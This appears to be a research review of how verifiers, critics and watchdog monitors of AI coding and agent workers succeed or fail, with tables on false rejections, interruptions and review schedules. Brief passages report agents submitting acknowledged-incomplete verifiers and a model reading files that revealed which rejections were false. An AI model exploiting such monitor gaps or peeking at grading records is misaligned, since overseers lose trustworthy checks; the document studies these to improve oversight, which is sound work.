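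Testing more patches to that other file would not have exposed the fault, and neither would testing wrong patches. The verifier should reject wrong patches anyway, and a rejection for the wrong reason looks the same. Another verifier by the same model protected the test files but allowed edits to the rest of the code. It accepted all four correct patches and rejected all ten wrong ones, so fixing the fault didn't require a more lenient verifier.

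For the other eight verifiers, no correct sample passed in full. In the banking task, for example, the agent had used all 20 of its allowed runs in the environment and could no longer replay its sample. All eight agents acknowledged in their final messages that this testing was incomplete but submitted the verifiers anyway. Setting GPT-6 Astra to reason harder made it use up its allowed runs more often (on 77 of 127 tasks instead of 4 in one set-up) and barely changed its overall score.

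A verifier can pass its own tests and still reject correct work. GPT-5.6 wrote two verifiers for a booking-cancellation task, each in different agent software. One passed its own tests but then rejected all seven correct submissions because it required the raw text of each function call to be JSON. Its tests missed the problem because their samples left that text out. The other verifier's test never ran, but it accepted all seven. Both rejected all 20 wrong submissions. The false rejections were partly the result of a gap in the benchmark, whose instructions didn't specify a format for the raw text.

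The researchers recommend tracing each condition to a requirement in the task, then testing the verifier on a correct submission that varies whatever the task leaves free. In the shop, this would mean trying a page that reads "Free shipping". They haven't measured how much this helps.

### A failed test that never ran

A verifier can also write good tests that the surrounding software runs incorrectly. This happened in *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026), where Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services from written specifications, five times each. The services handled documents and payments, room bookings, and equipment loans. A verifier in a fresh context wrote tests for each service, and a release gate blocked any program that failed one. All 15 programs passed the study's hidden tests, so every block appears to have been a false rejection.

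| Verifier | Tests that were wrong | Programs blocked, of 15 | Blocked after the test software was fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, from the specification | 1.9% | 13 | 6 |
| Claude, from the specification and code | 1.0% | 11 | 6 |
| Claude, from the specification, then also the code | 0.7% | 14 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5, from the specification, then also the code | 2.3% | 4 | 0 |

Many of the tests were written to repeat one check with several inputs. The test software called them without any inputs, so they crashed on every program, including a reference program known to be correct. The software recorded each crash as a failed test. This defect caused 282 of the 323 verifier test failures on the reference program.

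The remaining failures were mistakes by the verifiers. Most of these tests required a specific behaviour where the specification left the choice open, such as accepting passwords with characters that the program couldn't encode.

Even a small share of wrong tests can block a lot of good work if the gate requires every test to pass. If each of n tests has an independent chance q of wrongly failing a correct program, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, which is about 50% for 100 tests with q = 0.7%. But the share of wrong tests doesn't determine the number of blocks. GPT-5.5 had the highest share and blocked nothing once the software was fixed. Sion and April counted a test as wrong if the reference program failed it, but the program under review may still have passed it by making a different choice where the specification allowed one.

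### Checks that stay with a finished program

Some checks stay in place after a program is approved and judge every later run. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) studied programs that agents wrote to do a task without consulting a model at every step. One task was the arcade game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers. In some of the programs, Codex also wrote standing checks on the conditions the program relied on. A check raised an alarm if a run contradicted the condition at least three times and contradicted it more often than it confirmed it.

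The researchers ran the programs in the original game and in altered versions, including one where the divers swim away from the submarine. They compared the standing checks with a general monitor that learned the usual range of various statistics from 20 normal runs and raised an alarm when one left that range. They also asked Codex to write a separate monitor once each program was finished. A program counted as failing if it kept less than half its usual score.

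| Seaquest | Failures missed | Alarms in the unchanged game | Alarms in a changed game where the program still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program's own checks | 52% | 21% | 23% |
| General monitor | 3% | 3% | 73% |
| Monitor written on request | 25% | 1% | 8% |

The programs' own checks missed more failures than either monitor and also raised more false alarms in the unchanged game. Adjusting the threshold didn't help because normal play often contradicted the conditions too. Raising an alarm at the first contradiction, regardless of how often the run confirmed the condition, would have cut misses to 11% but set off alarms in 79% of normal runs.

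The general monitor was accurate when nothing changed, but it mostly detected change, whether harmful or not. Only 36% of its alarms in altered games concerned a failing program, compared with 80% for the monitors written on request. A much simpler rule, which raised an alarm when a run achieved fewer than half the usual number of rescues, missed 7% of failures and gave false alarms in 5% of unchanged runs. This rule works only where the program can observe its own success.

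These rates also depend on the task. In three of the other four settings, Codex's own checks raised no false alarms but missed more than half of the failures.

How well the checks work also depends on what the agent is told they are for. When Cao and colleagues asked for monitors that recorded every kind of object and the range of every number, the monitors missed no failures but raised alarms in 99.8% of unchanged runs. In another test, the researchers told Codex that only an alarm could call it back to repair the program, and that an alarm in an unchanged game would call it back unnecessarily. Its new checks missed 6% of failures, compared with 69% under the standard instructions, while false alarms rose only from 6% to 10%. The improvement came from checking whether rescues kept happening within a set time.

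### What a false rejection does to the work

A worker that receives a false rejection usually changes correct code. Cuadron and Gupta showed this by deliberately sending wrong verdicts to GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra while the models worked through 100 of the BOBA chains, each with 20 requests. Whenever a submission failed the hidden tests, they told the worker that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the code. They sent the same message after some correct submissions, chosen at random. The message contained no details about the failure, only an order to fix the code and submit again.

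Across the two models, the workers received 4,438 of these false rejections. They resubmitted the code unchanged only about 1% of the time. In about 97% of cases they changed the code and it still passed the tests, and in about 1.6% they broke it. Some changes that passed may still have damaged something the tests don't cover.

| Correct submissions rejected | Chains completed, GPT-5.6 | Chains completed, GPT-6 Astra | Model calls spent on needless repairs |
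|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 44 | 49 | none |
| 0% | 60 | 64 | none |
| 10% | 58 | 64 | 9% to 10% |
| 20% | 54 | 58 | 16% to 19% |
| 30% | 46 | 61 | 21% to 23% |
| 40% | 49 | 53 | 27% to 28% |
| 50% | 47 | 53 | 31% to 34% |

With 100 chains in each cell, differences of a few could be chance, but the overall pattern is clear. Rejecting one correct submission in ten did little harm, while rejecting half removed most of the benefit of having a supervisor. At that rate, a chain received seven or eight false rejections on average, each adding a small risk that the worker would break correct code. Such breakage ended the chain in 10 cases for GPT-5.6 and 12 for GPT-6 Astra.

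A real reviewer would probably do worse than this supervisor, which noticed every failure. In the same study, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra did little better than guessing as reviewers.

These workers showed little sign of ignoring rejections, as people tend to do with an alarm that is often wrong. They rarely resubmitted unchanged code, even when half of their correct submissions were rejected. They repaired 37% of their real mistakes at the two lowest rates of false rejection and 29% at the two highest. That drop could be chance, or it may reflect a longer and more confusing conversation.

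A false alarm can also prevent a later failure from being repaired. Cao and colleagues replayed ten-day deployments in which a monitor could call the agent only once, so a false alarm before the game changed left no call for the real failure. In Seaquest, replacing the programs' own checks with the general monitor recovered 35% of the deployment's normal value. The gain was 21% when early false alarms no longer used up the single call.

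Needless calls may still be worth accepting when a missed failure keeps causing losses. In another task, adding and removing servers for a simulated online service, the general monitor called the agent in 83% of changed deployments, compared with 42% for the programs' own checks. The general monitor remained the better choice overall until each call cost as much as 3.7 days of normal operation, although its calls were a net loss in deployments where the program was still working.

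Needless calls don't always make a program worse. When the researchers called Codex back to 40 Seaquest programs even though nothing had changed, the average score rose by 15%. However, four of the programs lost more than 10% of their score.

### Letting the worker contest a verdict

A worker in Sion and April's study could dispute a false rejection. For each failed test, it was told which requirement it had supposedly violated, what input had caused the problem and what the program had done. It didn't see the test itself, but it could reject the finding if the finding contradicted the specification.

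In one room-booking run, the worker correctly pointed out that the reported errors came from a defect in the test software, which called the verifier's tests without their inputs, and it did not change its program. None of the study's correct programs became incorrect, even though workers received many invalid findings.

But the objection didn't get the program released, because the gate still counted the disputed tests as failures. The researchers discovered the defect only after all the runs had finished. They recommend showing a person which tests the worker disputes and why, and having the software reject tests it can't run instead of reporting them as failures.

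A worker also needs some information to dispute a verdict. Cuadron and Gupta's message gave no example of what was wrong, which may be why the workers almost always changed their code. An accident in the first version of that experiment supports this explanation. GPT-5.6 could open files that recorded which rejections were false, and it read at least one in 13% to 19% of its attempts. It resubmitted its code unchanged after 11.3% of false rejections in that version, but after 1.2% in the attempts where it hadn't read any of the files. Once the researchers hid the files, the rate was 1.4%.

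Neither study shows how often a worker would dispute a justified rejection. Such disputes could be a serious problem, since the GPT models, when acting as reviewers, had approved most of their own wrong implementations. If a worker's objection were enough to overturn a verdict, many of those mistakes would get through.

An objection should therefore lead to a check that doesn't depend on the worker's opinion. If the worker says a test is broken, the system can run it on a program known to be correct. If the worker says a requirement doesn't exist, the verifier should have to show where it comes from. In the shop, the verifier would find nothing in the request or the terms that requires the text "Shipping: €0.00", so it should drop that test. The developer would have to decide whether customers who return part of an order must pay for shipping, because the terms don't cover this.

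## Interrupting a run that would have succeeded

When a verifier rejects sound work, the work still exists and the worker can point to it, but a watchdog intervenes before the work is finished and changes the rest of the run. A watchdog can be right most of the time about which runs are in trouble and still leave a team with fewer completed tasks than it would have without one.

### When an intervention pays off

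Vasudev and colleagues ran the same tasks with and without a critic model. In one pass through 100 questions, their worker got 58 right alone and 54 right with the critic. The score fell by four because the critic disrupted 11 runs that would have succeeded and recovered seven that would have failed.

The recovery rate, r, is the share of failing runs that the watchdog turns into successes, here 7 of 42, or 17%. The disruption rate, d, is the share of successful runs that it turns into failures, here 11 of 58, or 19%. If a share p of runs fail without the watchdog, it gains p·r and loses (1 − p)·d, so the success rate changes by

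p·r − (1 − p)·d.

This is positive only when p is greater than d/(r + d). In the example, that threshold is 53%, but the worker failed only 42% of the time, so the critic did more harm than good.

If r and d are equal, the threshold is 50%, and the watchdog helps only a worker that fails more than half the time. For the watchdog to help a worker that fails one task in ten, r has to be more than nine times d. The same watchdog can therefore become harmful when the team switches to a better worker.

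Vasudev and colleagues suggest measuring the three rates in a small pilot before turning on a watchdog. In their pilot of 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the worker failed 89% of the time. The critic rescued 12% of the failing runs (r) and ruined 56% of the runs that would have succeeded (d). The worker's failure rate is above the threshold of 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%, so the critic should help. The expected gain is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 points. The critic was worth having despite the high d because only 11% of runs would have succeeded without it.

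In the full test on 202 tasks, the critic helped, but by at most 2.8 points. One reason for the gap may be that a worker that fails 89% of the time succeeds on only five or six of 50 tasks, which is very little data for estimating d.

### An accurate critic that made workers worse

The critic was a small model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained to predict whether a run would fail. Its AUROC was 0.94, which means that it would rate a random case from a failing run as riskier than a random case from a successful run 94% of the time. AUROC doesn't measure what happens to a worker after the critic interrupts it.

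When the predicted risk passed a threshold, the system used one of two methods. Rollback undid the worker's action and made it try again. The other method left the action in place, warned the worker that it might lead to failure, and asked it to reconsider. The researchers tested both methods on three workers and three benchmarks: ALFWorld; HotPotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles; and GAIA, whose research questions often require tools such as a web browser.

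| Benchmark and worker | Success alone | With rollback | With warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| HotPotQA, GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 68.7% | 66.7% |
| HotPotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | 36.7% |
| GAIA, Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 12.2% | 10.0% |
| GAIA, GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 27.8% | 31.1% |
| GAIA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 14.4% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9% | 7.8% |
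| ALFWorld, GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.0% | not given |

These results are for a calibrated critic, whose probabilities the researchers had adjusted to be less overconfident. The worst and best results with either critic both came from the uncalibrated critic's warnings: MiniMax lost about 34 points on GAIA, and Qwen gained 2.8 points on ALFWorld. Many of the smaller differences could be chance, but MiniMax's losses are far too large for that. GAIA had only 30 tasks, each run three times, so the test could reliably detect only changes of at least about 12 points, compared with about 4 on ALFWorld.

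The same critic hurt MiniMax much more than GLM, partly because it interrupted MiniMax more often. Calibration cut interventions per task from 2.5 to 0.7 for GLM but only from 2.8 to 2.7 for MiniMax. MiniMax also handled interruptions badly. The critic kept sending it back until it ran out of steps, which raised the share of HotPotQA questions it left unanswered from 3% to 46%.

On HotPotQA, the critic was hardly better for Qwen than random interruptions. Qwen scored 57% alone, 51% with the critic in this comparison, and 49% with random interruptions at the same rate. Its score fell to 42% when random interruptions hit half of all steps. Qwen also did worse than it had alone at all six alarm thresholds that Vasudev and colleagues tried. Most of the harm seems to come from the interruption itself.

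Nearly all of the harm came from interruptions at steps 0 and 1, the first two, in runs where the worker would have answered correctly straight away. Asked which star of the television series *Roseanne* is in *Scream 2*, Qwen immediately identified Laurie Metcalf. The critic interrupted at step 0, so Qwen started a search, which set off another alarm. After three interventions and 18 steps, Qwen had used up its allowance without giving an answer.

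Forbidding interventions at steps 0 and 1 recovered 2 to 3 points. But on ALFWorld, where interrupting had helped slightly, allowing only late interventions removed the gain. With rollback, Qwen's score rose from 5.8% to 6.9% when the critic could intervene at any time, but fell to 4.3% when it had to wait. The differences are small, but they suggest that a waiting period mostly protects workers that are often right immediately. Few coding tasks end within two steps, so the exact rule is unlikely to carry over to them.

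Replacing the standard warning with a fuller explanation of the flagged action, written by the worker's own model, didn't reliably help either. Qwen's score on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its score when working alone, while MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. The explanation added no new evidence, so when the worker was right, it only gave a more detailed reason to reconsider a correct action.

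### What a perfect critic could achieve

A better critic would interrupt fewer runs that were going to succeed. To see how much that could help, Vasudev and colleagues calculated the result of intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail. They compared it with letting the worker finish the task twice and always picking the better result.

| Worker on HotPotQA | Alone | Perfect critic, rollback | Better of two finished runs |
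|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 68.0% | 75.0% |

The gap between the last two columns shows that rollback is a weak remedy even for runs that need one. The researchers call this gap a "disruption tax", which is misleading because a perfect critic never disrupts a successful run. Rollback rescued 18% of Qwen's failures, 16% of GLM's and 11% of MiniMax's, while a second attempt from the start rescued 26%, 23% and 31%.

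A team gets the full benefit of two runs, though, only if a perfect judge chooses between them. When the researchers asked a model to choose from the answers alone, it was right 51.7% of the time, about the same as chance. Two complete runs also cost twice as much as one. The approach is more promising where a reliable test, such as a proof checker, can make the choice than where the team must rely on a reviewer that approves half of the broken work.

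Vasudev and colleagues also list recoveries and disruptions for each worker across HotPotQA and GAIA, but those counts don't fit their other results. They list 66 recoveries and 31 disruptions for Qwen, which would be a net gain, but every version of the critic lowered Qwen's score on both benchmarks. The success rates in the tables above are safer to use.

### Recoveries and disruptions that happen by chance

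If a second attempt alone succeeds in a quarter of the failed cases, some of the "recoveries" under a critic would have happened without it, and so would some of the disruptions. Comparing one run with the watchdog to one without it attributes every change in outcome to the watchdog.

Repeated runs of the same task commonly end differently even at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model pick its most likely next word and should make runs repeatable. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two sets of coding runs that differed only in what happened after a failed first attempt. The first attempts should have had the same results, but 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) succeeded in one set and failed in the other. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) likewise found that setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce the variation between repeated evaluations.

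Even if a watchdog does nothing, chance will make some tasks switch between failure and success from one run to the next. About as many should switch each way, so the overall success rate barely changes, but the switches still count towards r and d. In the formula, p·r is then about equal to (1 − p)·d, so d/(r + d) is about equal to p. A watchdog that does nothing therefore appears to have a threshold close to the worker's failure rate, whatever that rate is.

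When successes are rare, chance can make d look very large. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran three multi-agent systems on 200 difficult web tasks, and roughly one run in ten succeeded. They then repeated 54 successful runs three times each without any watchdog, and 85 of the 162 repeats (52%) failed. A watchdog that had no effect on those repeats would therefore have had a measured disruption rate of 52%. That is nearly the same as the 56% in the ALFWorld pilot, where the worker also succeeded about one time in ten.

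The systems and tasks were different, so this doesn't prove that the critic in the pilot was harmless. But it makes the 56% a poor basis for predicting how the critic would affect a better worker. With the pilot's r and d, the formula predicts that the critic would lower the success rate of a worker that fails 50% of the time by 22 points. If most of the measured disruption was chance, the real loss would be much smaller. Running the worker twice without the watchdog, as well as once with it, would show how many results change by chance. Chance can't explain MiniMax's losses, since it moves results in both directions.

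### Replaying the worker's own action as a placebo

Canale and Soulis build this correction into *ReplayRCA*. They call the continuations from the worker's own action a placebo, because these restart the run in the same way but without the supervisor's replacement. If four of five continuations succeed after the replacement and one of five succeeds after the placebo, the intervention gets 60 points instead of 80.

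For their live test, Canale and Soulis had five supervisors watch the same 87 recorded runs, of which 62 had failed and 25 had succeeded. Each supervisor could replace one irreversible action per run, such as a refund or an e-mail. The researchers deducted 5 points for every intervention, even a useful one, to represent the disruption of interrupting.

| Supervisor | Net score per run | Effect on failing runs | False alarms, of 25 | Effect on successful runs |
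|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +29.1 | +45.5 | 2 | +0.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +27.5 | +43.5 | 3 | +0.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +21.7 | +35.5 | 1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +19.7 | +32.9 | 8 | +0.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +18.1 | +30.6 | 3 | 0.0 |

The two effect columns exclude the 5-point charge. GPT-6 Luna interrupted almost a third of the successful runs and did no measurable harm. An effect of +0.8 means one extra success in five continuations of a single run, so it is best treated as zero. In most of these false alarms, the supervisor issued a refund or sent an e-mail in place of the worker's action, and the worker then completed the task.

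Because the harm is so small, even Luna would be worth using to monitor a fairly reliable worker. On a failing run, it gains 32.9 points and loses 5. On a successful run, it loses 5 points in 8 of 25 cases, or 1.6 on average. If these rates held for other workers, Luna would be a net benefit whenever more than about 5% of runs failed, compared with a threshold of 82% in the ALFWorld pilot.

That comparison favors the supervisors, because Canale and Soulis chose successful runs that were hard to disturb. They replayed 65 recorded successes from an early point and drew the 25 test runs from the 41 that succeeded again at least four times out of five. The 24 they dropped were the fragile ones, which an unnecessary intervention seems most likely to make fail. The rule was reasonable, because it is hard to tell whether an alarm was false if the run might have failed anyway. But the near-zero effect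 therefore applies to robust successes, and Luan and colleagues' repeats suggest that many successes on hard tasks are fragile.

The table also includes only 17 false alarms across all five supervisors. Qwen 3.8 Flash, the strongest worker, produced 18 of the 25 successful runs and none of the failing ones, so a supervisor could have scored well by recognising Qwen's style and not interrupting it. But the supervisors raised false alarms on 18% of Qwen's successes and only 8% of the other workers', so they weren't simply favouring Qwen. Qwen's ability to recover may still partly explain why the false alarms were harmless.

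### Explaining a failure and preventing one

Canale and Soulis tested whether a model that can explain why a run failed would also be good at watching a live one. They gave models the complete record of a failed run, told them that it had failed, and asked for one step to change and the action to take instead. They scored each answer with the same placebo method. Four models did both this task and the live one on the same 62 failing runs.

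| Model | Effect with hindsight | Effect live |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 |

GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at explaining failures but had the weakest live results. Its gap of 14.5 points is the only one of the four that is clearly more than chance. Sol intervened in all 62 failing runs, so its problem was where it intervened or what it did there.

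In 81% of its interventions in failing runs, Sol made the worker read something, such as a document or an order, instead of correcting the action the worker was about to take. The other supervisors did this 41% to 48% of the time. Sol also tended to intervene earliest, on average about a third of the way through the run. In 25 of the 62 runs, it intervened before the step it had itself named in hindsight.

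Canale and Soulis think this explains the gap. Suppose a worker hasn't read the current refund policy and is going to issue the wrong refund at step 40. If a supervisor makes the worker read the policy at step 5, the worker still has to apply it correctly 35 steps later, and may get the amount wrong. Someone who knows how the run ended can enter the correct refund at step 40.

The hindsight results only partly support this explanation. Corrections that made the worker read something were nearly as effective as those that redid the faulty action (+41 versus +47 points), and corrections in the first quarter of a run did better than those in the middle. The failures differed between these groups, so the comparison is imperfect, but neither reading nor intervening early seems harmful in itself. Sol may have chosen the wrong thing to read, or used its one intervention on the first problem it noticed,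 before a worse one occurred.

The limit on where a live supervisor could act explains little of the gap between Sol's hindsight and live scores. About 90% of Sol's hindsight answers named a step where it could also have intervened live, and those answers scored +48. In the hindsight task, Sol could also see the rest of the run and knew that it had failed, which a live supervisor can't. Gemini and Haiku did about as well without that information, so the gap isn't general. Sol's results still show that a team can't choose a watchdog by testing how well it explains past failures.

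### Why the two studies give such different pictures

In Vasudev and colleagues' experiment, interventions lowered one worker's performance by up to about 34 points and produced gains of at most a few points. In *ReplayRCA*, interventions rescued many failing runs and did not harm successful ones. The two studies differ in nearly every part of their design.

| | Vasudev and colleagues | Canale and Soulis |
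|---|---|---|
| Watchdog | Small model trained to predict failure | General models that reason before answering |
| Intervention | Undo a step or add a warning | Replace an action with a specific one |
| How often | Up to about three times per task on average | Once per run |
| Where | Any step, often the first | Before irreversible actions |
| Tasks | Questions and household chores | Refunds, recalls and stock corrections |
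| Successful runs tested | All of them | Only those that usually succeeded again |
| Correction for chance | None | Placebo |

The strength of the critic probably explains part of the difference in harm. The supervisors in *ReplayRCA* intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs and in no more than eight of the 25 successful ones, so they had few chances to disrupt a run that would have succeeded. *Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also reports good results with a strong monitor. Under GPT-5.2's guidance, a GPT-5-mini worker still solved at least 88% of the coding tasks it had solved alone, and it solved 14% to 24% of the tasks it had failed alone.

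A stronger critic can't explain the difference in recoveries, which more likely comes from the type of intervention. Even a perfect critic with rollback would have rescued only 11% to 18% of the failures on HotPotQA, while the supervisors in *ReplayRCA* raised the success rate of failing runs by 31 to 46 points. A worker learns from a rollback only that something may be wrong, whereas a replacement action can open the document the worker overlooked or issue the correct refund.

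Luan and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They had a model look for symptoms of trouble, such as repeated actions or an ignored error, and restarted failed runs from where the symptom appeared, with an instruction suited to it. This repaired 20% of the failures, compared with 4% when they restarted from a random point without information about the symptom. Because they changed both the restart point and the instruction, it isn't clear which mattered more. They intervened only in failed runs, so the results don't show how many successful runs the method would disrupt.

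More detailed feedback can help a worker fix mistakes but also lead it to break working code. Cuadron and Gupta gave workers that had made a real mistake either a message that verification had failed or the same message with the names of the failing tests. Naming the tests raised Claude Opus 5.5's repair rate from 17% to 45%. It also raised the share of attempts in which the model broke a test that had to keep passing, from 7% to 12%, because the model changed more of the code. The extra repairs far outnumbered the extra breakages, but only because these workers had real mistakes to fix.

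A vague message doesn't always do much damage. Cuadron and Gupta deliberately sent false rejections that were just as uninformative, yet GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra broke their correct code less than 2% of the time. This may be because a coding worker can rerun its tests to see that the program still works, while a worker that has just recalled an actress's name may have no quick way to check it. The models were also much newer than MiniMax-M2.1, so their ability may have mattered as much as their tests.

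Those workers still had their earlier conversation. When Cuadron and Gupta rejected one correct submission in ten and gave each false rejection to the worker in a new conversation, GPT-6 Astra broke a passing test 3.5% of the time, GPT-5.6 7% and Kimi K3 11%. A worker that starts afresh has to work out what the code does before it can change it safely. This is a reason to interrupt a worker within its conversation instead of restarting it, even though a fresh start can help a reviewer. Restarting a worker also makes a verifier's needless request more likely to damage working code, as happened with the Django patch in TeamBench.

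The choice of successful runs makes it hard to know how far the low harm in *ReplayRCA* would generalize. Vasudev and colleagues included lucky successes and counted some of that luck as disruption, which exaggerates the harm. Canale and Soulis removed the luck but also the runs most likely to be harmed, so their estimate is probably too low. Measuring how much harm false alarms do to an ordinary worker would require replaying all of its successful runs, including fragile ones, many times each with the intervention and with the placebo.

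## When to review: events, fixed intervals or every step, and what each costs

How much a watchdog helps also depends on how often it checks the worker's actions. The watchdog in the online shop checked every command, but it could have checked only when the worker changed an existing test, or once every five steps. This choice affects how much a team pays for review, how far an error can spread before anyone sees it, and how many chances the watchdog has to interrupt a run that is going well.

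A live reviewer can check a run at fixed intervals, at intervals that change with the state of the run, or at every step. The table compares these schedules with event-driven review for a run of n steps in which the reviewer sees each action before it runs.

| Schedule | Model calls | Steps an error can spread before review | Failures it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| On an event | One per event | All those before the next event | Errors that set off no event |
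| Every k steps | About n/k | Up to k − 1 | Damage between checks, and runs that end before the first check |
| Adaptive | Fewer when the run looks healthy | Up to the longest interval, minus one | Errors that begin while the run looks healthy |
| Every step | n | None | Problems that build up slowly, if it reads each step alone |

If the worker waits for the verdict, each review adds its full length to the run. If the worker keeps working, the run is no slower, but the verdict arrives late. When a review takes 20 seconds and a step takes five, the worker is four steps further on by the time it gets a warning. The worker therefore has to wait when the reviewer must be able to stop a refund or an e-mail. The supervisors in *ReplayRCA* made the worker wait only before irreversible actions, so the rest of the run wasn't delayed.

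### How false alarms add up

Each additional check of a healthy run increases the risk of a false alarm. With n independent checks and a false-alarm rate of f per check, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. A 51-step run that is checked every third step gets 17 checks, so the chance is 16% if f is 1% and 58% if f is 5%. With 60 checks, those chances rise to 45% and 95%. To keep the chance below 5% over 60 checks, the reviewer would have to raise a false alarm in fewer than one check in a thousand.

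Checks of the same run are rarely independent, because the reviewer sees much of the same evidence each time. A watchdog that misreads a legitimate edit at step 20 will probably misread it again at step 21. False alarms therefore affect fewer runs than they would if the checks were independent, but each affected run gets more of them. The average number per run is still the number of checks times the false-alarm rate, so a 5% rate produces an average of three false alarms per 60-step run when every step is checked.

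The number of checks also affects whether a watchdog is worth having, because each extra interruption can raise the disruption rate, which counts ruined runs. A team that measures this rate with one check every ten steps can't assume it will stay the same when the watchdog checks every step.

### Rules at every step

Checking every step takes little compute if an ordinary program does it. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes LivePlan, which assigns each action of a coding agent to a phase of the work, such as finding the faulty code, editing it or testing the result. Before an action runs, LivePlan uses fixed rules to check for ten signs of trouble. For five of them, it blocks the action, for example when the agent is about to submit a patch it hasn't tested or is stuck in a loop. For the other five, such as spending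 seven steps in a row in one phase, it lets the action run and adds advice.

LivePlan calls a language model only when a rule fires. The model reads the bug report and the recent steps, then suggests what to do next. If it has already given advice in the last five steps, the worker gets a standard message instead. LivePlan can block the worker at most five times in a row, so a worker that doesn't change course won't get stuck.

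The rules take a few milliseconds to run. The adviser cost $0.01 to $0.06 per task and added roughly 6 to 40 seconds. The total cost sometimes rose by more than the adviser's share because the worker did more work. With DeepSeek-V3, the average run grew from 16 steps to 30 and the cost per task rose from $0.05 to $0.15, partly because LivePlan stopped the worker from skipping its tests. With MiniMax-M2.5, the cost per task stayed at $0.24.

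Liu and colleagues compared LivePlan with an adviser that intervened every five steps, on Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified. "Successes lost" are tasks that the worker solved alone but failed with the monitor.

| Worker | Solved alone | Solved, adviser every 5 steps | Solved, LivePlan | Successes lost, adviser every 5 steps | Successes lost, LivePlan |
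|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 28.8% | 34.1% | 16 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 26.1% | 28.4% | 11 | 2 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.5% | 58.0% | 17 | 7 |

The two methods rescued about the same number of failing tasks, 99 with the regular adviser and 92 with LivePlan. LivePlan did better overall because it lost only 11 successes, while the regular adviser lost 44. Each task ran only once per method, so some of these changes are due to chance, but the gap in lost successes is large.

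One failed run shows how advice at regular intervals can go wrong. At step 10, the worker had opened the file with the bug and was looking at the right lines. The adviser wrongly concluded that the worker hadn't found the bug and told it to keep exploring, so it explored for five more steps. At step 15, the adviser suggested a fix, but the worker had already decided to stop and submitted without a fix.

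LivePlan's rules weren't very selective either. They called the adviser on 83% of MiniMax's tasks, although MiniMax could solve 52.5% of the tasks alone. Even if the rules fired on every task it failed alone, they also fired on at least two thirds of those it solved. One reason may be that the rule about staying in one phase only weakly separates successful runs from failed ones. The longest stretch in a single phase averaged 5.6 steps in successful runs and 7.6 in failed ones. Most of these false alarms did no lasting harm, since only seven of MiniMax's successes turned into failures.

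Rules also miss errors of reasoning. When Wang and colleagues, the developers of Cadence, ran LivePlan on the 300 bug reports of SWE-bench Lite, the worker failed to fix 152 of them. On 35 of these (23%), LivePlan never gave guidance. The worker had changed the wrong part of the code, written faulty logic or fixed only part of the bug, and its pattern of actions showed no sign of the error. On the other 117, LivePlan gave guidance and the worker still failed, so missing alarms explain only a minority of the failures.

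### What changes with the interval

A model that reads the run at fixed intervals can detect reasoning errors, but someone has to choose the interval. Wang and colleagues tested intervals of 3, 5, 9 and 15 steps on the same 300 bug reports, with GPT-5-mini as the worker and the stronger GPT-5.2 as the monitor. At each interval, the worker paused while GPT-5.2 read its recent steps and added advice.

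Of the 155 tasks that GPT-5-mini had failed alone, it solved 37 when the monitor checked every 3 steps and 22 when it checked every 15. At every interval, it still solved at least 128 of the 145 tasks it had solved alone. More frequent checks used more tokens (the units of text that models read and write, and that providers charge for). Checking every 3 steps instead of every 15 raised average token use from 0.30 to 0.45 million on the tasks it had solved alone, and from 0.49 to 0.70 million on the tasks it had failed.

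The researchers conclude that failing runs need close supervision, while healthy ones do well with little. But they sorted the tasks by the result of one earlier run, so some of these changes are due to chance, and the totals are more reliable. The worker solved at least 165 of the 300 tasks with a check every 3 steps and at least 150 with a check every 15, compared with 145 on its own. The monitor may therefore have helped very little at the longest interval.

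### A schedule that adapts

No one knows in advance which runs will fail, so Cadence adjusts its review schedule during the run. It first reviews the run at step 5, before the worker carries out its proposed action. If the run is on track or has only small problems, Cadence allows the action, adds some advice and lengthens the interval between reviews by two steps, up to a maximum of 20. If the worker is stuck or about to make things worse, Cadence discards the action, has the worker propose another and resets the interval to five steps.

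In a healthy 60-step run, Cadence makes six checks, at steps 5, 12, 21, 32, 45 and 60, whereas checking every five steps would take 12. If it discards the action at step 21, it checks again at step 26. Cadence has no verdict that leaves the worker alone, so it gives advice at every check, even in a perfect run.

In the main test, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the worker and GPT-5.2 the monitor. The worker ran in mini-swe-agent, where it types commands freely, and in Moatless, where it chooses from 11 fixed tools. Token counts are in millions per task and include both models.

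| Monitor | Solved, free commands | Tokens | Monitor calls | Solved, fixed tools | Tokens | Monitor calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 1.42 | none | 24.0% | 0.32 | none |
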